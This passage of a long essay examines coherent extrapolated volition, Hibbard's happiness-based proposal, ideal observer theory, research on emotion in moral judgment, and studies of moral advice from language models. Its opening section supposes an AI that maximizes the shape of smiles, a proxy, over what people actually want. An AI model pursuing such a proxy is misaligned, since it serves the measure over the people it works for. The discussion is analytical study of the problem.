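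Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, argues that Yudkowsky's position is inconsistent. Yudkowsky assumes that a superintelligent machine could not tell a human from a doll or a drawing, which any ordinary person can do. But he also says that the rules will change if humanity screams, which requires CEV's own AI to recognize screams. Hibbard asks how CEV's AI could read emotions reliably if no other machine could.

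Hibbard is right that CEV needs an AI that can read emotions, and that a very intelligent machine would know a smile from a drawing of one. But the machine's goal also has to make that difference matter. In Hibbard's plan, simpler machines decide what counts as happiness, and their answer becomes the goal of more intelligent ones. If the simpler machines learned only the shape of a smile, their successor would know that a drawing isn't happy but would have no reason to care. In CEV, a smile is only evidence of what someone wants, so the AI has a reason to discount a waiter's forced smile. This advantage depends on giving the AI the right goal in the first place, which Yudkowsky considered the harder problem.

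*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* retells the smiling-faces story and adds that people make the same mistake. Once a measure becomes their main objective, they tend to maximize it instead of what it was supposed to track. For example, call centre staff who are paid by the number of calls they finish may start hanging up on customers.

Hibbard also denied that prediction is a special feature of Yudkowsky's theory. He thought any intelligent system predicts the future to serve its values, so extrapolation belongs in a theory of intelligence. Without it, he wrote, CEV looks much like his own proposal, which combines everyone's happiness into one value, gives future happiness a heavy weight, and counts unhappiness for more than happiness. He thought this extra weight on unhappiness matched the greater weight Yudkowsky gives to "no". The main difference he saw was that he wanted the machine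 to keep interacting with people, while Yudkowsky's would compute a final answer in advance.

The last part is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky describes his procedure as a first step that humanity may replace. The two proposals are also less alike than claimed, because Hibbard's AI predicts what will make people happy, while Yudkowsky's predicts what people would want, and they may want things other than happiness. Suppose a widow could take a pill that would end her grief and leave her cheerful. An AI that maximized her happiness would have good reason to give it to her. If she thinks she ought to grieve for her husband, and would still think so after long reflection, an AI that followed her volition would not give it to her.

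By 2008, Hibbard had changed his proposal so that the machine had to value people's "long-term life satisfaction". This is a much better target than smiles, since people can be satisfied with lives that include a lot of sadness. He acknowledged a mistake in the original column in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012).

### Whose feelings go in

CEV extrapolates the wishes of all human beings alive when the AI starts. Arbital argues against both widening and narrowing this group. Including other mammals might commit the future to preferences we would find very strange, and if people would care about animals after reflection, the AI will protect animals anyway. Living people can object to being left out and withdraw their support, which the dead cannot do, though a majority of the living may decide to include them. Young children and people who have never heard of AI are included,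 because ignoring living people who have no power would be worse than ignoring the dead.

These reasons mix fairness with the practical aim of preventing fights over the AI. They do not settle whose feelings matter morally. Supporters of a rival proposal, sentientist coherent extrapolated volition, argue that excluding animals and conscious machines is like extrapolating only men. Women would then matter only as far as men, on reflection, cared about them. Arbital's reasoning allows the reply that women would rightly refuse to cooperate, but this makes excluding them unwise without explaining why it is wrong. The practical argument doesn't clearly support an equal vote either. One commenter on the article pointed out that the rich might demand weight in proportion to their influence, and that others could argue for counting everyone who has ever lived.

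Extrapolating everyone's volition means including cruel people. Arbital suggests a fallback in case 90% of humanity turn out to be selfish even after reflection. The AI would also extrapolate the volition of the people who contributed to the project, and that volition could veto the result. After a veto, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of a person that would disregard other people if it had the power to.

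Some recent writers have asked how bad a cruel person's extrapolated wishes would be. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, which the LessWrong user habryka posted in April 2026, argues that dictators do many of their worst acts to stay in power and would not need to if their position were secure. The post adds that Putin has friends, probably loves some people, and shares most of humanity's sense of beauty. It grants that a ruler who hated a man called Bob might torture him forever, which would be terrible, but considers it unlikely that the ruler would create trillions of copies of Bob to torture. Several commenters disagreed. One replied that some people enjoy terrorizing others for its own sake, and that a zealot might still want a hell after he stopped believing in God.

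The argument continued in May under a reply titled *many individual cevs are probably quite bad*. One commenter guessed that about 1% of people would have more sadism than empathy if they were under no pressure, and that the figure might be about 10% for people who had gained great power. Another thought that a Hitler who knew everything would lose his reasons for hating Jews but might keep the hatred, because he enjoyed feeling superior. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about how unlimited reflection changes people, so the percentages reflect only how worried the writers were. Even habryka wanted a broad range of people included. CEV would count a ruler's hatred of Bob as one volition among billions, and it would count Bob's volition too.

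*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down". If idealized people approved of kindly lies, an AI that followed their volition would tell such lies. The paper proposes a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that no wish can override. It defends these as means that almost any set of goals requires, and leaves people to differ about everything else. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure because he expected that if he listed ten rights, at least three would be wrong. The paper's list is shorter, but it still takes a side against people who would rather be comforted than told the truth. If a dying man asked the AI to say that his estranged daughter had forgiven him when she hadn't, the AI would have to refuse under the paper's rules, even if everybody on reflection would want it to say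 so.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) aims to help a messy collection of people and groups pursue their different goals as AI develops, without assuming that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. It puts immediate, practical goals ahead of a superintelligence's final one. Yudkowsky would also leave many differences alone. If extrapolated people all want to avoid being killed but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and let them choose their own toppings.

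## Whether a moral verdict needs feeling

The AI in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has to predict what people would feel, but it does not need to feel anything itself. An ideal observer who was dispassionate in the strong sense would have no feelings either. It is not obvious that either could reach a moral verdict.

A story from the primatologist Frans de Waal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, helps to separate three questions here. J., a handyman in a French seaside town, spent a whole day fitting a skylight for a neighbour he barely knew. The neighbour ate lunch in front of him without offering him any, and J. asked for no money, though the work was worth more than 600 euros. A few days later the neighbour suggested that they take a diving course together, which cost about 150 euros. J. said he would love to but couldn't afford it, and the neighbour went alone.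 Most of us feel annoyed with the neighbour and also think that he behaved badly. We can ask:

- Does our annoyance cause us to think that he behaved badly?
- Is the annoyance part of what it is to think so?
- Was his behaviour bad because people, or an ideal observer, would react to it in this way?

Whether a moral judgment involves feeling and whether wrongness depends on feeling are independent questions, according to the encyclopedia. Fear may cause a climber to think that a ledge is dangerous, though the ledge would be just as dangerous if nobody were afraid of it. Similarly, annoyance might alert us to a wrong that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. We can also judge an act wrong without feeling anything, even if its wrongness depends on feelings, as the reader in Hume's example does with a crime in a history book.

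Experiments mostly test whether feelings cause moral judgments. An ideal observer theory that treats the observer's reaction as a feeling requires only that this feeling be what makes an act bad.

### Patients who feel less for other people

People need the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, for normal emotions, especially social ones such as compassion, shame and guilt. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six patients whose vmPFC had been damaged on both sides of the brain in adulthood, two by tumour surgery and four by burst aneurysms. None of them showed the usual slight sweating in response to disturbing pictures. Five had severely reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth had milder losses. Their intelligence was largely normal,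 and earlier research suggested that patients like them still know ordinary social and moral rules.

The researchers compared them with twelve patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. Everyone read 50 short scenarios, each ending in a question of the form "Would you do this in order to achieve that?" Eighteen raised no moral issue. Eleven were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to turn a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 were "personal", such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Ten other healthy people rated how emotional the proposed actions were, giving the personal ones an average of 5.9 out of 7 and the impersonal ones 3.0.

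The three groups gave similar answers to the non-moral and impersonal scenarios. Eight of the personal scenarios were easy. Almost nobody in the comparison groups would abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, for example, and none of the patients would either. The patients differed on the other thirteen, such as whether to smother your own baby to save a group of people. The odds that a patient would say yes were 4.7 times those for a healthy person and 5.4 times those for someone with damage elsewhere. So if one healthy person in five would say yes, just over half of the patients would.

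Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they already knew, such as "don't harm people" and "save as many as you can". These rules conflict only in the hard scenarios, where most people's horror at the act helps them decide.

This is good evidence that feeling affects some moral judgments, but it does not show that every moral judgment needs feeling. Despite their reduced emotions, the patients gave the usual answers to the easy scenarios, which healthy people rated as just as emotional as the hard ones. The patients were also asked what they would do, so one who said yes may still have thought the act wrong. The result does not show that feeling improves moral judgment either, since a utilitarian could say that the patients did better than everyone else on the hard cases.

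The patients were not free of emotion either. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets any. An earlier study found that patients with vmPFC damage refused unfair offers unusually often, which the researchers attributed to poorly controlled anger.

McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory. These patients approved of sacrificing one person to save others less often than healthy people did, and showed more emotional arousal while they decided. This fits the idea that aversion makes people refuse. Guy Kahane, in *On the Wrong Track* (2012), noted that patients with vmPFC damage reach their utilitarian answers faster than healthy people, so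 they are probably not replacing feeling with slow calculation.

It is hard to tell how much of the effect is due to the loss of feeling. A review by Schneider and Koenigs (2017) lists problems with decision-making, imagining the future, recognizing emotions and memory among the effects of vmPFC damage. Daryl Cameron and colleagues found in *Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is associated with impairments* (2018) that both the deliberate and the spontaneous judgments of patients were weaker. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018), such patients also tend to judge acts by their results and neglect intentions. A patient might therefore see little wrong with an attempted poisoning if the victim didn't drink the tea. This could be because he doesn't resent the poisoner, or because he has trouble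 keeping in mind an intention he can't see.

Some newer studies test whether these patients care about other people. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024), 25 patients could earn rewards for themselves or another person through physical effort. They worked less hard for the other person than 15 patients with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people did. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (2026), Scheffer, Reber and colleagues expected 13 such patients to avoid empathy when they had the choice. Before seeing each of 40 photographs of child refugees, participants chose whether to concentrate on the child's feelings or describe the child's appearance. The patients chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for people with other brain damage and 37% for healthy people, and the differences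 were not significant. Choosing to think about a child's feelings does not prove that someone shares them, but the result counts against treating these patients as simply indifferent.

### Psychopathy and the rules of the classroom

The patients in the 2007 study had decades of normal emotional life before their injuries, during which they could learn what cruelty was. People with psychopathy, who have little empathy or remorse, are in some ways a better test because many have been like this since childhood.

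James Blair tested psychopaths in 1995 with a task that psychologists had designed for children. Neil Levy describes it in *Psychopaths and blame*. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong even if the teacher allows it. They treat the rule about talking as a convention and the rule about hair as independent of authority. Blair compared ten psychopathic patients in secure hospitals with ten other patients there, and found that the psychopathic patients did not reliably draw this distinction. He attributed this to their lack of empathy. On his account, if another person's pain doesn't trouble you, you won't see it as a reason that holds whatever the teacher says.

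But the psychopathic patients tended to say that every transgression, from hair-pulling to breaches of convention, was wrong no matter who allowed it. They may have condemned everything to improve their chances of release from the secure hospital.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, changed the task so that prisoners could not simply condemn every act. They told 109 prisoners how many of the acts on a list were moral wrongs and asked them to pick these out. Prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to claim that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

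Psychopathy may still affect moral judgments that standard dilemmas miss, since these dilemmas mostly concern physical harm, which people can often judge using rules learned in words. Elise Cardinale and Abigail Marsh, in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015), separated physical harm from emotional distress in a study of people in the community, and found that psychopathic traits affected judgments about causing fear. Rules might help less with these judgments. If a man tells a colleague that he knows where her children go to school, he has not hurt anyone or said anything false, but imagining hearing the remark helps us see what is wrong with it.

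### Disgust with nothing to do with the case

If feelings cause moral judgments, a feeling from an unrelated source might change those judgments. In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotized people to feel disgust at an ordinary word and reported that these people judged acts more harshly when the description contained that word. Other psychologists tried unpleasant smells, films and dirty rooms, and many reported a similar effect.

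Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished experiments on whether disgust from an unrelated source makes people's moral judgments more severe. On average, disgust increased severity by 0.11 standard deviations, which is about two points if people rate an act's wrongness out of 100 and their ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. Psychologists are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the effect disappeared (−0.01). *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* (2024) still describes it as unclear whether the effect replicates and whether other emotions, such as anger, would do the same.

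Some experiments suggest that disgust has no special role in moral judgment. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water, and those with a hand in ice water were the harshest. In a second experiment, the vomit made people recommend harsher punishment for offences against purity than for other offences, whereas ice water did the opposite. In *Moral judgment modulation by disgust is bi-directionally moderated by individual sensitivity*, Ong, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues (2014) showed people disgusted faces too briefly to notice. On average, this made them more willing to accept sacrificing one person to save several, but the direction of the effect depended on how sensitive they were to disgust.

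These results matter less for ideal observer theory than they may seem to. A man who condemns a shoplifter more harshly because his own hand is freezing lets an unrelated feeling affect his verdict, which Brandt's calm observer wouldn't do. The experiments show that unrelated feelings have little effect on verdicts, which is good news for anyone who wants to rely on human reactions. They don't test whether we would condemn J.'s neighbour if we felt nothing about what he did.

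Haidt's stronger claim is that moral judgments usually come from quick gut reactions and that people find reasons afterwards. As evidence, he cites interviews in which people condemned a harmless case of incest between a brother and sister but couldn't say why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Jacobson replies that they did have reasons, since the siblings took a great emotional risk even if nothing went wrong. People may feel the force of a consideration before they can put it into words, in which case feeling and reason are not opposed.

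Josh May argues that the findings on brain damage and psychopathy don't show that morality in particular depends on emotion. In *Moral Reasoning on the Brain* (2020), he holds that all reasoning needs emotion, so people with emotional impairments will reason worse about many subjects. He compares moral thinking with mathematics and language, which we do not regard as matters of feeling, and contrasts it with judging beauty. If he is right, a human judge with no emotions would do badly because of how human brains work, but a different kind of mind might reason well without emotions.

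### The words and the music

Suppose someone with very little feeling answers every moral question as the rest of us do. A philosopher who thinks feeling is part of moral judgment can reply that this person is only repeating other people's moral words.

Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, describes Dan, a friend of the psychologist Elton McNeil who had a successful career in the media. When Dan was in high school, his best friend died of leukaemia. At the funeral Dan noticed that he felt nothing, and that night he realized that he wouldn't miss his parents if they died either, so he rolled over and went to sleep. As an adult he could talk about right and wrong like anybody else, though Denham says, in a borrowed phrase, that he "knew the words of morality but did not hear its music".

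Denham also imagines a man who, because of a brain injury, sees only lines and colours when he looks at a painting. With a book that lists which arrangements of lines stand for which objects, he could measure the canvas, look up the results and correctly say that it shows a bowl of fruit. The rest of us simply see the fruit, which Denham thinks is closer to how we ordinarily make moral judgments.

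The comparison does not quite support the charge that unfeeling people make no moral judgments. The man with the book correctly believes that the painting shows a bowl of fruit, though he lacks the usual way of finding out. Dan may likewise believe that it is wrong to cheat a widow, having learned it as most of us learn that arsenic is poisonous. But somebody who could see pictures had to write the book, and the man cannot correct its mistakes. If other people taught Dan his morality, he may depend on their reactions in the same way.

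The claim that psychopaths merely repeat moral verdicts they have heard also needs a test, because otherwise its supporters can dismiss any right answer a psychopath gives. One test is to pose new cases in which the familiar rules conflict. The patients in the 2007 study answered strange questions about babies and boxcars, so they were not just repeating what they had heard. But their answers differed from everyone else's where rules alone did not settle the matter, as we should expect if feeling normally helps there.

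*Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), by Bertram Gawronski and Nyx Ng, describes another test, an online study in which some participants judged whether they personally found an act acceptable and others judged whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. So for at least some of them, it is too simple to say that they know what others think and don't care.

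### Whether the observer's own reaction must be felt

None of these experiments shows whether the reaction that makes an act right or wrong has to be a feeling. An ideal observer is not a typical human being with part of the brain missing, and in Firth's theory it could react by experiencing an act as ruled out. The question is whether something that has never felt anything could have a reaction of the right kind.

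In *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons*, Coetsee uses an imaginary psychopath called Silas to argue that appreciating a moral reason involves a certain kind of feeling. Coetsee notes that this kind of psychopath comes from "philosophical folklore" and may have little in common with real patients. Silas and his cousin Juliet see a relative punch Benvolio. Juliet tries to stop the fight because Benvolio's pain disturbs her. Silas tries just as hard, but because the sight of other people's pain makes him itch. Even if Silas pays attention to the same things as Juliet and acts in the same ways, as Coetsee supposes, he still seems to miss the moral reason that she appreciates.

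We can adapt the example to an ideal observer that itches whenever it considers a cruel act. Cruelty is then wrong if "wrong" means that the observer would oppose the act, but not if it means that the observer would feel disapproval, because an itch is not disapproval. Most people will think that this observer lacks something, but what it lacks may be concern for the victim rather than a particular feeling. A person who wants to be rid of an itch would be happy with a cream that stopped it, and would then have no reason to help Benvolio. So Silas probably couldn't behave just like Juliet in every situation, including one where he could buy the cream.

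A better rival to the feeling observer wants people not to suffer but has no accompanying feeling. A cream would not satisfy this observer, since it wants Benvolio's pain to stop. Campbell leaves this possibility open when he says that benevolence might be only a desire. The view even counts as a form of sentimentalism on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's liberal definition, which includes desires and plans along with emotions.

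On Coetsee's view, someone who once felt the force of a moral reason may later recognize reasons of that kind without feeling anything, as a magistrate might when she hears her thousandth burglary case. But this wouldn't apply to an observer that had never felt anything.

Brandt thought it a merit of Firth's theory that it explains why we bring our sympathies into moral reflection. If the observer's desires are unfelt, the theory explains this only in part. Sympathy for Benvolio usually includes wanting his pain to stop, so it would still indicate what the observer wants, but the distress that comes with the sympathy would have no further role.

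### An adviser that works from the user's values

Alternatively, the judge may need no feelings because other people supply theirs. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose software of this kind. A user tells it what she cares about, or it works out her principles from her answers to questions about cases. It then collects facts that she has no time to check and ranks her options by how well they fit her principles. For example, it might find her a restaurant that buys meat only from farms that treat animals well. It could also take account of her partner's values when she books a table for two.

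They compare the adviser with Firth's observer trait by trait:

| Firth's observer | The artificial moral adviser |
| --- | --- |
| Omniscient and omnipercipient | Gathers and uses the facts that matter by the user's standards |
| Disinterested | Favours no particular person or thing unless the user tells it to |
| Dispassionate | Has no emotions, including love or compassion |
| Consistent | Gives the same advice for the same values and facts |
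| Otherwise a normal human being | Isn't a person, but a normal person uses it |

Giubilini and Savulescu write that the adviser would be dispassionate "exactly like Firth's ideal observer". It would be more dispassionate than that, because Firth's definition excludes only emotions toward particular individuals as such. Giubilini and Savulescu openly depart from his absolutism. The adviser's statements all have the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", so two users can get opposite advice about the same act. They defend this as respect for people's autonomy, but say the software should contain basic limits, such as a refusal to recommend killing or stealing.

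In reply to the objection that morality needs emotion, they list what emotion does for us. It replaces calculations we don't have time for, and it draws our attention to things that may matter morally. They think software could do both better. Emotion also moves us to act, and they suggest that devices could warn us when our physical state might distort our decisions. For example, low blood sugar seems to make couples more aggressive towards each other, so a sensor could prompt them to postpone an argument.

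On a Humean view, to believe that something is wrong is to disapprove of it, and disapproval is an emotional attitude. They concede that the software adviser "cannot replace" approval or disapproval. The user therefore has to make the moral verdict, and the adviser tells her what follows from it.

This division works well when a person's principles are better than her feelings, but badly when her feelings are better, as in the case of Huckleberry Finn, which Coetsee discusses. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes that doing so is stealing and that stealing is wrong. If Huck had typed in his principles, the adviser would have recommended handing Jim over, and its ban on recommending theft would have supported the same advice. Software that had asked Huck about many particular cases might have detected that he cared about Jim. But it would then have had to determine whether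 this was a moral insight or a weakness, the same question that confused Huck.

Giubilini and Savulescu have a partial answer. They expect some of the adviser's advice to seem wrong to the user, and think this will make her reconsider. The adviser might tell a committed utilitarian that she ought to give away half her income, and she might then decide that she should give a third, or give up utilitarianism. Her sense that something has gone wrong acts as a check on the software. But the advice might seem wrong to her only because she likes her money, and the adviser can't tell her whether that is the reason unless she gives it a standard for judging.

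The claim that software could draw our attention to what matters has a similar weakness. The software would flag whatever is relevant by the user's own standards, but pity sometimes makes people notice something their standards left out. Other critics worry that people who rely on such advice will lose the ability to judge for themselves. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers have instead proposed a "Socratic" assistant that would question users about their reasons and let them draw their own conclusions.

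Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose a hybrid method for building human morality into AI and try it on who should get a donated kidney. They hope to avoid errors caused by ignorance, confusion and bias. As in the artificial moral adviser, the moral input has to come from people, so the system doesn't need sympathy of its own for the patients on the waiting list.

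### What people think of a language model's advice

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni, who led the 2012 study of prisoners, and his colleagues asked 299 American adults to rate explanations of why acts were right or wrong. People had written some of the explanations and the language model GPT-4 had written the others, but the participants didn't know this. They rated the model's explanations higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When then asked which explanations came from a computer, they did better than chance, perhaps because the model's seemed so good.

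Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher who writes The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

Other studies are less favorable to the models. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*, found that ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five. Its advice swayed participants either way, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had affected them. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People Expect Artificial Moral Advisors to Be More Utilitarian and Distrust Utilitarian Moral Advisors*, found across four experiments with 2,604 people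 that participants trusted moral advice less when they believed it came from an AI. So people seem to like what the models write more than the idea of taking moral advice from a machine.

The high ratings don't prove that a judge without feelings can reach good moral verdicts. Ratings measure how advice strikes the reader, and a fluent, considerate answer can be wrong. The models also learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who loved, resented and pitied one another, and developers then trained them further on human judgments of their answers. They are in the same position as the man with the picture book, but with far more material. If a model gives wise advice about a dying parent, it may be drawing on what thousands of people wrote about grieving for theirs.

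To find out whether a moral verdict needs feeling, we would have to build a system that knew all the non-moral facts but had never encountered anyone's approval or disapproval, and see whether it condemned cruelty. Nobody has built such a system, and one that learned about human beings would have trouble avoiding their moral opinions, which are among the facts about them. Some philosophers also think we can't rule out feelings in AI models, so these models may not be examples of unfeeling judges.

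### Predicting a feeling without having it

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) makes a similar division. The AI does the computing, and the people whose wishes it extrapolates have the feelings. An AI could work out that Fred would be horrified at having killed Steve without being horrified itself, just as an astronomer can work out a star's temperature without getting hot. Yudkowsky hopes the AI can do this without creating a simulated Fred who really is horrified.

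Ideal observer theory allows the same separation. Cruelty can be wrong even if no ideal observer exists to disapprove of it, and a person or machine could know that cruelty is wrong by working out what such an observer would feel. A theorist can therefore hold that the reaction that makes acts wrong is a feeling, and still accept moral verdicts from something that feels nothing.

The artificial moral adviser begins with principles that its users already accept, and they can object when the results seem wrong. But CEV's AI predicts how people would react after learning and reflecting far more than anyone has. Suppose it predicts that after another fifty years of reflection, people would no longer grieve for the dead. No living person has done that reflecting, so no one can say from experience whether the prediction is right. An AI that had never grieved could not check it against its own experience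 either, so the prediction's accuracy would depend entirely on how well the AI had learned to model us.

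## Whether calm and full knowledge would leave a reaction, and the same one

Suppose the AI correctly predicts that people would stop grieving for the dead after another fifty years of reflection. They might have learned something that made grief pointless, or they might have thought about death so often that it no longer moved them. The AI would make the same prediction in both cases, but only the first would give us a reason to stop grieving.

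Ideal observer theory has the same difficulty, because knowledge and reflection can change a feeling without correcting it. They may also make a mind too remote from ordinary people to share their concerns, or leave two equally well-informed minds with opposite reactions.

### Feelings that do not survive the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposes testing desires by cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. He calls a desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade. For example, a man who went hungry as a child might now fill his house with tinned food. Whenever he reaches for another tin, he pictures his full cupboards and the nearby shop. If the urge would fade after enough of this, it is irrational by Brandt's test. Velleman (1988)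 calls the person who undergoes the process a patient, though it involves no therapist, only repeated exposure to the facts.

We could test moral feelings in the same way, and trust only the approval and disapproval that would survive it. In 1990 the philosopher Allan Gibbard raised a difficulty for this kind of test. Someone who vividly pictures what digestion does to food may lose his appetite for dinner, even though he was not mistaken about the dinner and his wish to eat it was sensible.

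Brandt could reply that the man should also repeatedly picture the taste of the food and the company of his friends. His disgust might then wear off, as a medical student's does. But repetition can weaken good feelings too. A nurse who has seen hundreds of frightened patients may pity the next one less, although she knows more about fear than she did in her first week. Her pity would have faded through habit, so it would be a mistake to treat the change as a discovery about patients.

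Adrian Piper makes a related complaint in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. She argues that Brandt's process is a form of conditioning, which might separate healthy desires from unhealthy ones but not rational desires from irrational ones. Brandt had said that a desire is irrational only if repeated exposure to the facts "would actually diminish it", and not merely if we can conceive of its fading. Piper rejects this distinction because "would" already refers to imaginary situations. Brandt seems to be right on this point. A wine glass would break if we dropped it and a cannonball wouldn't, though we can conceive of a cannonball breaking. Piper's complaint about conditioning is harder to answer.

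Loeb (1995) objects that a person's reaction also depends on how we present the facts. A donor may feel a great deal when she sees a photograph of one starving child and very little when she reads a table of deaths, though the table contains more information. Brandt needs to specify which presentation counts as ideally vivid, which is hard to do without first deciding how strongly the donor ought to feel.

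Firth's observer doesn't have to choose between the photograph and the table, because it imagines every child at once. But we don't know what it would feel under those conditions. An ordinary person who tried to take in every child's burial and every birth at once might be overwhelmed or go numb. The observer has unlimited powers of imagination, so perhaps it would avoid both, but then we can't learn much about its feelings from ours.

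### An adviser who has seen too much

Philosophers have explored this remoteness most thoroughly in discussing what Rosati (1995) calls Ideal Advisor theories. These theories concern what is good for a particular person, whereas Firth's concerns right and wrong. On these theories, roughly, something is good for you if a fully informed version of you would want it for you.

What is good for you can differ from what your fully informed self would want for itself. If you want to go to the cinema, it is good for you to look up when the film starts, but your fully informed self already knows and has no wish to look it up. Peter Railton therefore proposed in 1986 that your good is what you would want yourself to want if you looked at your present situation with full, vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang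 2025) continues the debate about this account.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. He begins with two claims:

1. We can evaluate some lives only by living them.
2. Living one life can leave us unable to experience another without bias.

A man who has spent forty years as a monk can't find out what it is like to have been a soldier at twenty and never a monk. Sobel suggests that the best way around this would be for the adviser to live each life in turn, with amnesia after each one, and get all the memories back at the end. But the adviser would then remember the soldier's life from a standpoint the soldier never had, and might misjudge it. Recovering so many memories might also drive the adviser insane.

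Even a sane adviser might be a bad judge of an ordinary life. After its wide range of experience, it might think that the person it is advising would be better off dead. Sobel compares this to how we might regard our own lives after an accident that caused severe mental damage. We might find such a life unbearable because we compare it with the one we had before, although someone who had never known anything else might enjoy it. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel adds that the limitations that idealization removes play a basic role in "shaping our capacity to value in the ways that we do".

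An ideal observer might look at a village football match as we look at a hamster in a wheel, and feel neither approval nor disapproval when somebody cancels the match out of spite.

Rosati doubts that people would have reason to listen to a fully informed adviser. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, illustrates her point with the example of a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. The woman's adviser must be able to empathize with the friends to know how much this hurts them, and may then want her to stop. But the woman lacks that empathy, so she may care as little about the advice as a person who hates chocolate cares about the cravings of an imaginary self who loves it.

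Rosati also doubts that the adviser could have a settled character from which to compare lives. We can taste liquorice and peach ice cream without becoming different people, but to appreciate a life of sympathy and a life of callousness from the inside, the adviser would have to be sympathetic in one and callous in the other. If it can become anyone, it may have no personality of its own on which to base a preference for either life. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her objections don't apply to theories that require all the information a person can absorb, rather than all there is.

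### Railton's reply

Railton published his definition years before either objection, but it contains the start of an answer. We ask what the adviser wants the actual person to want, so the adviser's own tastes don't settle anything. An adviser who has learned to love opera will not want a tone-deaf man to buy a season ticket, because it knows he would be bored. Similarly, it can see that a villager enjoys his football, even if the adviser would get little from the match.

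This deals with differences of taste. But the adviser can know exactly how much the villager enjoys his life and still think that enjoyment isn't worth much, which was Sobel's worry. To rule this out, we would have to stipulate that the adviser cares about the villager on the villager's own terms, which is close to Campbell's benevolence.

Loeb thinks that Railton does better than Brandt, but only by giving up his internalism, the idea that a person's good must connect with what can motivate her. In the case of the woman who hurts her friends, the more her adviser's wishes for her depend on an empathy she lacks, the less they can motivate her. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her motives. This reply helps if the woman would like to be kinder, since the adviser's wishes then connect with something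 she cares about, but not if she has no such ideal.

Both objections also require a lot from the adviser. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong summary of Sobel's argument, suggests that the argument fails if the adviser can make mistakes. It also reports an argument by Anton Tupa that someone could judge a life from facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. Some comparisons clearly don't need first-hand experience. As one commenter remarks, we don't have to spend a day being beaten by angry baboons to know that a day with a good book is better.

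### The same objections to extrapolated volition

Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) asked whether Sobel's objections also threaten coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). To find out what humanity would want, the AI may first have to work out what each person would want. They call this Personal CEV, and it looks a lot like consulting each person's ideal adviser.

They see one large difference between personal CEV and the theories of Railton and Brandt. Railton and Brandt tried to define a person's good, so their theories have to give a plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV is only a way for an AI to find out what someone values, so it can be useful even if it sometimes goes wrong.

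They then apply Bostrom's parliamentary model to a single person. The AI simulates many versions of that person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths. Some of these versions form a parliament, where they vote and trade with one another.

| Sobel's objection | Muehlhauser and Williamson on the parliament |
| --- | --- |
| A person's informed self at different times gives conflicting advice | Avoided, because the versions vote and trade |
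| The adviser misjudges past lives once its memories return | Avoided, because nobody undergoes amnesia |
| The amnesia and recovery drive the adviser insane | Avoided for the same reason |
| The adviser thinks the person would be better off dead | Probably still a problem |

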